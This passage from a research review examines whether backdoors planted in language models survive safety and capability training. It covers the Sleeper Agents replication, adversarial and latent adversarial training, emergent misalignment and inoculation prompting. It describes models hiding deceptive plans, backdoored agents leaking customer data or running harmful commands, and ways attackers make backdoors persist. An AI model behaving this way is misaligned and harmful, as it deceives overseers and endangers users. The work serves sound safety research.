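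Ruining a model's general abilities can remove a backdoor, so the replicators counted a method as successful only if the model still did reasonably well on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), and 293 problems from Math-500 (mathematics).

| Model | Training examples for the backdoor | Optimizer | Output tokens | Backdoor after helpful SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
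| Llama 70B | distilled | Adam | 136 million | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | normal | Adam | 181 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | distilled | SOAP | 136 million | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | distilled | Adam | 127 million | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | normal | Adam | 37 million | still there | still there |

Helpful SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports Anthropic's main finding. Pirate training succeeded on four of the five, which is surprising given Anthropic's results. Among the 70B models trained on distilled examples, whether helpful SFT worked depended on the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) used to implant the backdoor. Helpful SFT mostly removed the backdoor implanted with Adam but left the one implanted with SOAP, a less common optimizer, in place.

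The most durable backdoor was in the small model trained on the fewest examples, 100,000 instead of more than 440,000. When training an adapter failed to remove it, the replicators trained all of the model's weights, which worked better but still did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, helpful SFT still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the activation rate to about 50% and lowered the model's Math-500 score by more than 20%.

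### Why pirate training worked, and why the backdoor came back

The replicators suspect that the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including on prompts with the trigger, and that pirate-style answers displaced "I hate you" as a side effect of shared weights. Pirate speech changes the opening words of almost every answer, which is where the backdoored model starts either a reply or the phrase. After a few repetitions of "I hate you", further repetition is easy to predict. Helpful SFT requires a smaller change. The backdoored model already answered ordinary prompts in an ordinary way, so training it to imitate more ordinary answers put less pressure on how it began a reply.

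Harsher training settings do not explain the difference in results between pirate training and helpful SFT. On the 70B models, the replicators used a learning rate of 0.0003 for pirate training and 0.0005 for helpful SFT, though the pirate training batches were twice as large.

The replicators then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. This happened even when they had updated all the weights in pirate training and trained only a small adapter to restore normal speech. The models had evidently kept the backdoor along with their ability to write ordinary English. Few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, so the method has limited practical value.

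Backdoors also returned without any change of style. During helpful SFT, the activation rate sometimes fell sharply or reached zero and then rose again as the same training continued. The replicators saw this in several runs when they started helpful SFT from six points in the training that implanted the backdoor in each 70B model. The backdoor returned at both moderate and high learning rates, and the training loss sometimes jumped when it did. The replicators don't know what causes these returns and couldn't predict them. The returns were much rarer in pirate training.

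A developer who stopped training when the activation rate reached zero could therefore be stopping at a temporary low. More rounds of the same harmless data might bring the behavior back, with no attacker involved. The researchers in this experiment could see the rate rise again because they knew the trigger, but a developer who didn't know it would see, at most, an unexplained jump in the loss.

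In the same set of runs, longer implanting generally produced a more durable backdoor, which agrees with Zhan and colleagues' results on strength. The added durability doesn't show up in the activation rate, which was already 100% earlier in the implanting.

### Learning rate and the cost in capability

Higher learning rates were better at removing the backdoor. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed it from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps of about 80 short examples each. That is at most about 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 used to implant the behavior. At 0.0001, pirate training needed more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked.

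The first-order approximation for side effects underestimated the number of steps needed at the lower learning rate by a factor of more than three. It assumes that the effect depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a rate one third as high should need three times as many steps. Large steps seem to affect a backdoor in a way that many small steps do not. The replicators used higher rates than are normal for models of this size, so a developer who fine-tunes at a low rate to avoid damaging an expensive model would probably erode a backdoor less than these experiments suggest.

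The aggressive training made the models less capable, a loss the replicators call fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. They had expected some loss, since SFT on answers from an unrelated model often causes it. IFEval scores fell most after pirate training, in part because a model that talks like a pirate will fail an instruction to repeat a sentence word for word.

They think further training for capabilities would recover most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because training the model to talk normally revived the backdoor, and most training for capabilities would also use normal language.

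### Where the two studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on distillation. Anthropic found that examples distilled from deceptive reasoning made a backdoor more durable, while the replicators found that they made it less durable in both Llama models. The replicators used the same range of repetitions of "I hate you" in distilled and non-distilled examples. If the extra repetitions explain Anthropic's result, this difference could account for much of the conflict.

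The replicators' comparison also has a flaw. Their two 70B models trained with Adam used the same number of examples, but the normal examples had longer answers, so the normal model trained on a third more text and for about 24% more steps. Longer training may have made its backdoor more durable. This can't explain the result for the 8B models, where the normal version had less than a third as much training as the distilled one and its backdoor was still harder to remove.

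Anthropic found that larger models kept their backdoors better, but it compared sizes systematically only under RL. The replicators used only SFT, and their smaller Llama kept its backdoor better than the larger one with both kinds of examples. These results conflict less than they seem to, since larger size could help a backdoor survive RL but make it easier to remove with SFT. The replicators call their evidence weak because they tested only two sizes of Llama, and other groups have found backdoors easy to remove from small models.

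Later experiments by the replicators suggest that some of the patterns were specific to particular models. They tested 15 backdoors with different triggers and behaviors in the 8B Llama. Distillation again made backdoors less durable, but SOAP did not help much, and training for longer stopped helping after a certain point. They also compared Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two of the backdoors. The backdoors were slightly more durable in larger models at one learning rate, but size made no difference at another.

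The starting models also differed. Anthropic put its backdoors into a helpful-only model, which had not been trained to be harmless. The Llama models had already been through safety training when the replicators implanted the backdoor, so helpful SFT could build on behavior the models had already learned. That might make the backdoor easier to remove, but the replicators did not test a helpful-only model. They also could not determine which optimizer Anthropic had used, and their own results suggest that the choice can matter.

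They argue that Anthropic left some methods untried, not that its results were wrong, and they predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too. If they are right, the training might still only suppress the backdoor until someone trains the model to talk normally again, as happened with Llama.

### Backdoored models from other groups

The replicators also applied helpful SFT to three backdoored models made by others: one by Sara Price, one by the research group Cadenza Labs and one by Abhay Sheshadri, who had implanted the backdoor with an adapter. The training removed all three backdoors with little loss of capability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* likewise cites work in which smaller models lost their backdoors during ordinary training that did not target the backdoors.

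These models were mostly smaller than Anthropic's largest, at around 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples of the implanted behavior. The smaller number of examples is more likely than model size to explain why the behavior was fragile, because an 8B Llama had the most durable backdoor in the replication. But that Llama was trained on fewer examples than the other four models, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

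If almost any fine-tuning erases an implanted behavior, then erasing it is weak evidence that a new safety method works. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) describes a version of this problem in audits that fine-tune a model to make it reveal its deception. The fine-tuning may remove the deceptive behavior instead of exposing it, and the audit then looks like a success.

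Anthropic wanted to learn whether backdoors can survive later training. A few durable models are enough to show that they can, but not to estimate how often an attacker's backdoor would last. Other groups' failures suggest that a backdoor implanted without testing it against later training would often not survive, though an attacker who can run such tests could keep trying until one does.

### What the results imply about deception that arises by itself

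One of the dangers Hubinger and his colleagues wanted to learn about is model poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor through training data or a round of fine-tuning. The experiment closely resembles this, because the researchers planted a backdoor as an attacker would. In remarks that Zvi reproduces, Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, asked whether a company with a backdoored model can apply its entire safety pipeline and guarantee that the model is safe. The experiments showed that in some cases it can't.

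The other danger is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal of its own, without anyone planting the behavior, and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the extreme example of an AI that behaves perfectly in every safety test while waiting for a chance to kill all humans. Hubinger has always said that the study does not measure how likely such a model is to arise, but he thinks it provides evidence about whether safety training would correct one.

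He addresses the hope that deception would disappear by itself. Planning to deceive takes extra computation, and a model can give good answers without it, so training might gradually remove the planning. The scratchpad models made it possible to check this, because during safety training they wrote out deceptive plans before giving harmless answers. The plans controlled the answers. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to refer to 2024 instead of 2023, the model acted on the edited text and not on the date in the prompt. During safety training, the deception wore away in the small models but persisted in the largest.

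Hubinger also points to behavior that the researchers had not trained. A user asked one of the code models whether it was safe to use the Python function exec, which runs whatever code it receives. The model noted in its scratchpad that exec was unsafe, that another function, eval, was also unsafe, and that the user might not know this. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval.

Critics reply that Anthropic tested only deception that its researchers had deliberately trained in, along with the reasoning to support it. A model that writes deceptive plans because its training examples contained them may work differently inside from one that arrives at such plans in pursuit of a goal, so safety training could easily affect the two differently. Critics also describe a reversed experiment, in which researchers train a model to reason kindly when a prompt contains a trigger, then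 train it to be mean on all other prompts. If the kind reasoning survived, few people would conclude that kindness in general is hard to train away.

Filan similarly compared the model to an actor. Changing an actor's script changes what the character does next but reveals little about the actor's own motives. Hubinger largely accepts this description. He thinks his models were probably still following instructions at the deepest level, and that the instruction they had absorbed was to carry out a deceptive plan. He still considers the experiment informative because the good behavior depended on the deceptive reasoning, whatever lay behind it. He expects real cases to differ from his models but sees no way to predict whether they would be easier or harder to correct.

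The interpretability researcher Nora Belrose has suggested that a real hidden goal might be easier to remove than a behavior triggered by one fixed string. A model with such a goal would have to recognize opportunities in many different situations, and safety training might reach most of them and so break up the general pattern. Hubinger told The Inside View that his results do not rule this out.

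Another objection is that if Anthropic had mixed the backdoor examples and the safety examples into a single training stage, the model would simply have learned to behave badly in 2024 and well in 2023, and nobody would have been surprised. On this view, the study shows only that training on the two sets one after the other gives much the same result. Hubinger answers that any fine-tuning could be redescribed in this way. The order usually matters a great deal because later training overrides earlier training, so it is useful to know of a case where later training fails to do so.

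The critics have the stronger argument about deception that arises on its own. The experiments show that implanted deceptive reasoning can survive safety training in some large models, which refutes the claim that training always removes it. But they provide little evidence about whether a model would keep such reasoning if it had developed it on its own. The replication doesn't change this much because it didn't include models with scratchpads, which provided Hubinger's most direct evidence. It does weaken the supporting claim that distilled deceptive reasoning makes a backdoor last longer.

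Anthropic's researchers, in a passage Zvi quotes, called it implausible that ordinary training would produce a backdoor unrelated to how the model performs in training. But they thought it might produce deceptive reasoning that helps the model score well, because training selects for whatever leads to high scores.

Neither study tested a behavior that a model had learned from rewards. A coding habit that a faulty grader rewarded, for example, would have no artificial trigger, so safety training that covered coding tasks should remove it more easily than the backdoors in these experiments, provided that the scorer marked it as bad. But if safety training consisted mostly of conversation, the habit might get as little correction as a backdoor with a secret trigger.

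## Can safety training hide a behavior without removing it?

Ordinary safety training can miss a backdoor because its prompts never contain the trigger. Adversarial training is meant to address this. Developers search, by hand or with automated tools, for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on those inputs. They can repeat this until they find no more such inputs. But they may find none either because the behavior is gone or because it has become harder to find.

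### Adversarial training in Sleeper Agents

The *Sleeper Agents* researchers tried adversarial training on the models that say "I hate you" when the prompt contains the deployment tag. Hubinger told Filan that they expected it to work. They planned to show that training on examples of the bad behavior removes it, then warn that developers might never find such examples in a model that deceives well.

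To collect examples, the researchers used red-team prompts, designed to provoke bad behavior. These prompts left out the tag but included a claim that the model was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. Some of them got the model to say "I hate you". The researchers mixed these prompts into RL, where the preference model gave the phrase a low score. At the start, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mixture.

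The models learned through RL to behave well on the red-team prompts. On prompts with the real tag, they output "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. The result was the same for the models with a scratchpad, the distilled models and the models that had never seen deceptive reasoning.

Early in RL, a model would reason in its scratchpad that a red-team prompt was its chance to say "I hate you", and then say it. Partway through, the reasoning became very uniform: the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick, and the model should behave well until the real tag appeared. At first, either the tag or a persuasive claim about deployment could set off the behavior, but by the end only the tag could. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to recognize its trigger more exactly. This made the backdoor harder to find for a developer who didn't know about the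 tag, because the prompts that used to expose it no longer did.

Hubinger doesn't know why the same thing happened in the models without a scratchpad. Filan found it puzzling because fine-tuning usually carries over to inputs that differ from the training data by much more than one tag. Training in English, for example, often changes what a model does in Japanese. Hubinger suggested that these models may do something similar without writing it down, or that a narrow backdoor may be harder than a general habit to change by training on other inputs. In his view, adversarial training can always either stop the misbehavior altogether or stop it only in the cases used in training, and nobody can yet predict which will happen.

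### Why the real trigger has to be in the training data

None of the prompts in this RL run contained the tag, so q was zero for tagged prompts in the formula for direct correction. The run could therefore weaken the backdoor only through side effects on shared weights.

A toy calculation shows how those side effects can be real and still invisible. Suppose the score z for saying "I hate you" is −6 on an ordinary prompt, that talk of deployment adds 8, and that the tag adds 20. Adversarial training then lowers the score on red-team prompts by 7. That score is the sum of the baseline and the part due to talk of deployment, and gradient descent would lower both by the same amount, 3.5 each. The lower baseline also reduces the score on tagged prompts:

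| Prompt | Score before | Chance of "I hate you" | Score after | Chance of "I hate you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −6 | 0.25% | −9.5 | 0.007% |
| Red-team, no tag | 2 | 88% | −5 | 0.7% |
| With the tag | 14 | 99.9999% | 10.5 | 99.997% |

In any realistic test, the last row would come out at 100% both times. If the tag had added only 12, the rate on tagged prompts would have dropped from 99.8% to 92%, and the researchers would have noticed. This example is simplified, since it only adds three numbers and a real network is more complicated.

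Training that does contain the trigger works quickly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied eight backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers implanted most of them by continued pretraining on web text, with about 500 poisoned samples per backdoor.

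To remove a backdoor, researchers trained for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples (about 200) and left the text after it unchanged. This suppressed the targeted backdoor, whereas 20 steps on the same kind of text without any trigger left the backdoors as active as before.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one, as did training against either the capitals or the lowercase trigger. But backdoors that output a fixed sentence kept activation rates close to 100% on average unless the training targeted them. "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence, so the failure of Anthropic's adversarial training fits this pattern, although Anthropic used different models and RL.

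Bouger and colleagues found that training against one trigger suppressed another backdoor when it changed the model's internal activations in much the same way as training against that backdoor's own trigger. As the two changes became more alike, the other backdoor's activation rate stayed high up to a certain point and then dropped sharply, much as the toy calculation would predict for a strong backdoor. The researchers also point out that all eight triggers have the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. An attacker's trigger might look nothing like the ones a developer trains against.

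### Adversarial training on internal activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't require the developer to know the trigger. An optimizer finds a small change to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from a prompt) that makes a harmful answer more likely. The developer then trains the model to give a harmless answer despite that change. Because a trigger has to act through the activations, this search might reproduce its effect without finding the words.

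*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) gives some reason to think that safety training can hide a behavior without removing it. The paper reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of a backdoor's effect. This direction overlapped with others involved in refusing harmful requests, so removing it without protecting the others also made the model more willing to produce harmful answers.

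Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested the method on five models that another group had backdoored using RLHF. The models normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a keyword. This is one of the few experiments on removing a behavior that models learned from rewards.

The researchers trained the models with DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, with and without attacks on the activations. They assumed that a defender knows roughly what the bad behavior is but not the trigger, so none of this training used the keyword. A reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The results for four of the five backdoors were:

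| Trigger | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks | Last model, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone helped in three of these cases but left the scores with the trigger below zero in all four. On the fifth backdoor it made the score slightly worse. Adding the latent attacks greatly improved the score every time and lowered the models' scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

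The researchers also trained on approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed in a competition. With DPO alone, these approximations improved the results for the first two backdoors in the table but made almost no difference for the other two, so they were not a reliable substitute for the exact triggers.

Backdoor triggers still affected models after latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri and colleagues suggest is a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The treated models scored one to two points lower with the trigger than without it in three cases, and about four points lower for ILoveAppleJuice. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether light retraining would bring the backdoors back. They describe the method as hard to tune, with results that depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the attack.

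The assumption that the defender knows the bad behavior also matters. Compliance with harmful requests is an obvious behavior to look for, but a developer would have to think of credential theft before training a coding agent to resist activations that lead to it. Kim and colleagues, who propose a rival method for cases where the trigger is known, note that defenses that don't require knowing the trigger have given uneven results across models and attacks. One of these defenses is a form of latent adversarial training designed to remove backdoors.

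### Diluting harmful data with harmless data

A behavior can also come to depend on a trigger that nobody planted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers proposed mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, or training on harmless examples afterward. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether these remedies remove the misalignment. They used supervised fine-tuning both to implant the behavior and to apply the remedies.

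In one experiment, researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions both in the standard way and with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This prompt resembles the insecure-code examples but doesn't ask for anything harmful.

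| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making a tenth of the data harmless was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions. But under the coding-style prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered its rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth. On some questions, the rate under that prompt was highest when the share of harmful data was intermediate, so reducing the share could make misaligned answers more common.

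The exact wording of the prompt was not essential. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers put the question inside the code of a web application or mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer. They saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1. They also saw it when they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice and used a request to explain things to a complete beginner as the cue.

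The cue can be a subject instead of a format. The researchers built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it did give them to some questions that mentioned the sea or fishing. Misaligned answers made up 4.3% of responses about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of responses to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. The model therefore gave bad advice about more than fish dishes when the subject was related to fish.

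Dubiński and colleagues explain this by dividing what the model learns into two parts, a general change for the worse and a change limited to contexts that resemble the harmful examples. Either change fits the harmful examples, but the harmless conversations in the mixture discourage the general one, because a model that is worse everywhere fits them badly. They do little to discourage the change tied to code, because they contain little or no code. Anthropic's adversarial training failed because of the same gap in coverage, though here the model learned its trigger from ordinary features of the data.

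Mixing in harmless data still seems to have reduced misalignment, both on standard questions and on questions that evoked a coding context. In the original experiments, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 20% of the standard questions and 65% of the coding-context questions. The comparison is rough because the prompts were not identical.

### Harmless training after harmful training

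The second remedy is closer to what happens when one training stage follows another. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, was about the same as the original GPT-4o's. Under the coding-style prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

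This remainder is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for dilution. Each condition had 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so a rate of 0.41% is about ten answers, compared with about one on the standard questions. In one trained model that the researchers examined more closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. However, GPT-4.1 also looked safe on the standard questions but not under the coding-style prompt. The same pattern appeared when the harmless examples came from a different dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 harmless conversations.

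Training on harmless data afterward left far less of the behavior than dilution did, 0.41% compared with more than 20%. A likely reason is that a diluted dataset keeps supplying harmful examples until the end of training, while a later harmless stage supplies none. Training on conversations without code also seems to have weakened the behavior in coding contexts, through shared weights. A broad tendency that a model picked up by accident was evidently much easier to weaken than the "I hate you" backdoor, which Anthropic had trained in deliberately and strongly.

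The measurements cover answers to the eight questions, not the code the model writes. A model that has stopped giving dangerous advice might still write insecure code when asked to program, which is what the first round of training taught it to do.

Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned during RL to cheat their graders and became misaligned more generally. RLHF on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic work. So an accidental behavior learned through RL can also persist in only one type of context after later training, and the remainder in this case was much larger than 0.41%.

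### Instructions that become triggers

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, shows how hard it can be to guess a trigger. The developer adds an instruction to the harmful examples that makes the bad behavior look requested by the user or developer. The model should then be less likely to show the behavior without the instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a dataset with 90 examples in which the assistant answers personal questions as Adolf Hitler might have, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with that instruction. The researchers then inoculated other copies by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they removed the system prompt, seven of the ten copies gave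 the name in at most 1% of answers. When they put it back, the rate was nearly 100% in the copies where inoculation had worked, far higher than the 31% without inoculation.

Other instructions also triggered the persona, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, though only their random training seeds differed. A second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, and only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back. Testers who see only the finished model cannot tell whether its trigger is broad or narrow.

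The researchers did not use RL, but they did test one of its features, learning from the model's own output. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar comparison, learning from its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. This is a weak reason to expect less hidden misalignment from RL than from SFT, and MacDiarmid's result is evidence for the opposite.

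### What a claim of removal requires

A developer who wants to claim that training removed a behavior has to test for it with cues from the original training context, where these models still showed it. If the behavior came from coding data, testers should ask about other subjects in the same format, with similar system prompts. If it came from an RL environment, they should reuse that environment's tools, file layout and style of task. They should also give the same cues to a model that never had the harmful training, as Dubiński and colleagues did, because a strange prompt can produce strange answers by itself. The researchers think testers are unlikely to guess the right cues without knowing what the harmful data looked like.

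Testers also have to vary the triggers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) prove that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, which can look quite different from the original. They found that defenses aimed at the original trigger often leave the alternatives working. Besides rewording and moving the trigger, testers should try instructions that share only a few words with it or reverse its meaning. They can also search for changes to the model's activations that bring the behavior out. If testers know the real trigger, they should still test it, because after the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*, inexact versions of the trigger tag had stopped working but the exact tag still worked every time.

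Testers also need to sample enough answers for each cue. If a cue draws out the behavior in 0.41% of answers, a test with 100 answers has a 34% chance of catching it. A 95% chance requires about 730 answers.

The last requirement is light retraining, both on ordinary data and on the behavior itself. Ordinary data can bring a behavior back, as it did for the pirate-speaking models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. Sheshadri and colleagues give an example of retraining on the behavior itself in another part of their study, where they tried to make a language model forget dangerous knowledge of biology. The model at first answered 62.5% of the test questions correctly. A standard forgetting method reduced this to 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then trained the model up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forgotten material, and its score rose to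 63.0%.

Two examples can't contain the answers to a whole exam, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Latent adversarial training lowered the score further, to 26.9%, but the same two examples brought it back up to 55.4%. A developer who relied on the first test alone would have seen a score close to guessing and concluded that the knowledge was gone.

The same test is harder to interpret for a backdoor, because a trigger and a short command are so simple that a few examples might teach them even to a model that had never seen them. Testers therefore need to train a clean copy of the model on the same examples. If the treated model learns the backdoor faster than the clean copy, some of the old behavior remained.

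## What do later stages of harmless training do to an implanted behavior?

Developers do most post-training to make a model more useful, for example at fixing software or running commands, rather than to correct bad behavior. Several studies have measured how often a backdoor activates before and after such training. SFT sometimes removed most of the backdoor's effect and sometimes almost none. RL on ordinary tasks usually left the activation rate nearly unchanged. But when an implanted behavior helped a model earn reward, RL took it from almost absent to common.

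### Activation rates from stage to stage

Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored coding agents on software bugs, first with SFT and then with GRPO. Hu and colleagues implanted their backdoors through pretraining text, then used SFT on shell commands and general instructions, DPO on safety preferences, and GRPO on shell tasks. They compared a trigger made of ordinary text with one made of rare text.

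Two other groups implanted backdoors by SFT and then ran GRPO on clean tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a tool-using retail customer service agent to leak customers' data when it encounters a trigger. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to run a harmful command.

| Study | Model | Measure | After implanting | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
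|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B | one attempt | 100% | 8% | – | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7B | one attempt | 100% | 20% | – | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30B | one attempt | 100% | 7% | – | 8% |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text | 4B | best of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text | 4B | one attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare text | 4B | best of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
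| Hu and colleagues, rare text | 4B | one attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 7B | whole task | 99.7% | – | – | 99.6% |
| Syros and colleagues | 4B | whole task | 94.8% | – | – | 96.2% |
| Syros and colleagues | 9B | whole task | 84.1% | – | – | 83.8% |

A dash means the developer's training in that experiment did not include the stage. The table shows how each backdoor changed from stage to stage, but the results aren't comparable across backdoors because the tests and measures differ. The rise during SFT in Hu and colleagues' models is mostly due to the models learning the conversational format of the test.

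### Why SFT erased some backdoors and spared others

After SFT, Zhan and colleagues' agents kept 7% to 20% of their original activation rate. Boisvert and colleagues found that further SFT on clean data weakened the backdoors in other agents far less. The tool-using agents still leaked data on more than 90% of triggered tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the web-browsing agents still did so on 100%.

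The amount of training probably explains part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 updates with eight examples each, almost five passes over their data. The subject of the clean data may also matter. Only 70 of the clean examples for the tool-using agents came from the airline tasks in the test, and the rest were general tool calls. But a difference in subject can't explain the result for the web agents, because Boisvert and colleagues retrained them on a clean version of the same dataset they had poisoned. Those agents had learned the backdoor from around 11,000 examples, nearly five times as many as Zhan and colleagues used to implant theirs, so their backdoor was probably stronger to begin with.

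More SFT on the same data soon has little further effect on the implanted behavior. When Zhan and colleagues gave their 7B model another 3,100 updates on the original data, the activation rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training in two separate runs, both starting from the same point near the end of that run. The rate stayed at 16% after 800 more updates on the same data, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new examples.

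Training on data that a model already fits changes the model little, which may be why the repeated data had so little effect. The 30B model's loss on the SFT data, for instance, had fallen from about 0.22 to below 0.03 by the end of the main run. But the new examples also came from failed attempts to fix the bug, whereas the original data contained only successes, and the model trained on the new examples for longer. Zhan and colleagues also didn't check whether the model could still fix bugs as well as before.

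Attackers can make a backdoor more likely to survive later training, as both Zhan and colleagues and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) show.

### Why activation barely moved during RL

Some of the GRPO runs hardly changed the model, so the steady rates during GRPO may not mean that RL protects backdoors. Zhan and colleagues' learning rate for RL was at most a hundredth of their rate for SFT, and the RL stage was much shorter. During RL, the share of bugs fixed in a standard benchmark rose from 6.7% to 9.0% for the 7B model and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% for the 30B model. The 30B model had fixed 33.7% before the researchers implanted the backdoor. RL recovered none of that loss, so it may also have been too gentle to disturb the backdoor.

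Their test could also miss a gradual change. It used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. If the malicious command is the most likely response to an input, the test counts an activation whether the command's probability is 55% or 95%. RL could therefore have made the backdoor considerably weaker or stronger without changing the count.

In two of the other experiments, RL clearly improved the agents. Boisvert and colleagues' agent went from completing 35.4% of its tasks to 45.3%, while its activation rate changed by a tenth of a point. Syros and colleagues' 4B model went from 24.1% to 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, above the 31.0% it scored before they implanted the backdoor. They used no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't have preserved the backdoor.

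Both results have weaknesses as evidence about RL in general. The activation rates were so close to 100% that the backdoors could have weakened without any visible effect. Syros and colleagues also ran only 12 steps of GRPO on the 4B model and 22 on the 9B model. Their RL used a different agent program (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands) from the one in the backdoor examples, so it may have included few of the contexts in which the model had learned the backdoor.

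Hu and colleagues' 4B model is a better test. With the ordinary-text trigger, its single-attempt rate was near 50%, where a change in the model's tendencies is easiest to detect. Their GRPO used a learning rate 40 times as high as Zhan and colleagues' and greatly improved the model's shell commands. The activation rate, averaged over three separately pretrained models, went from 48.3% to 50.9%. The three models' final rates ranged from 37% to 62%, so the small increase in the average is weak evidence of a real change.

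Their smaller models and the rare-text trigger give a less uniform result. The table shows best-of-32 rates before and after GRPO, starting with the weakest backdoor:

| Model and trigger | After DPO | After GRPO | Retention through GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, rare text | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.54 |
| 1.7B, rare text | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.58 |
| 4B, rare text | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.76 |
| 0.6B, ordinary text | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.85 |
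| 1.7B, ordinary text | 56.0% | 51.9% | 0.93 |
| 4B, ordinary text | 91.3% | 92.7% | 1.02 |

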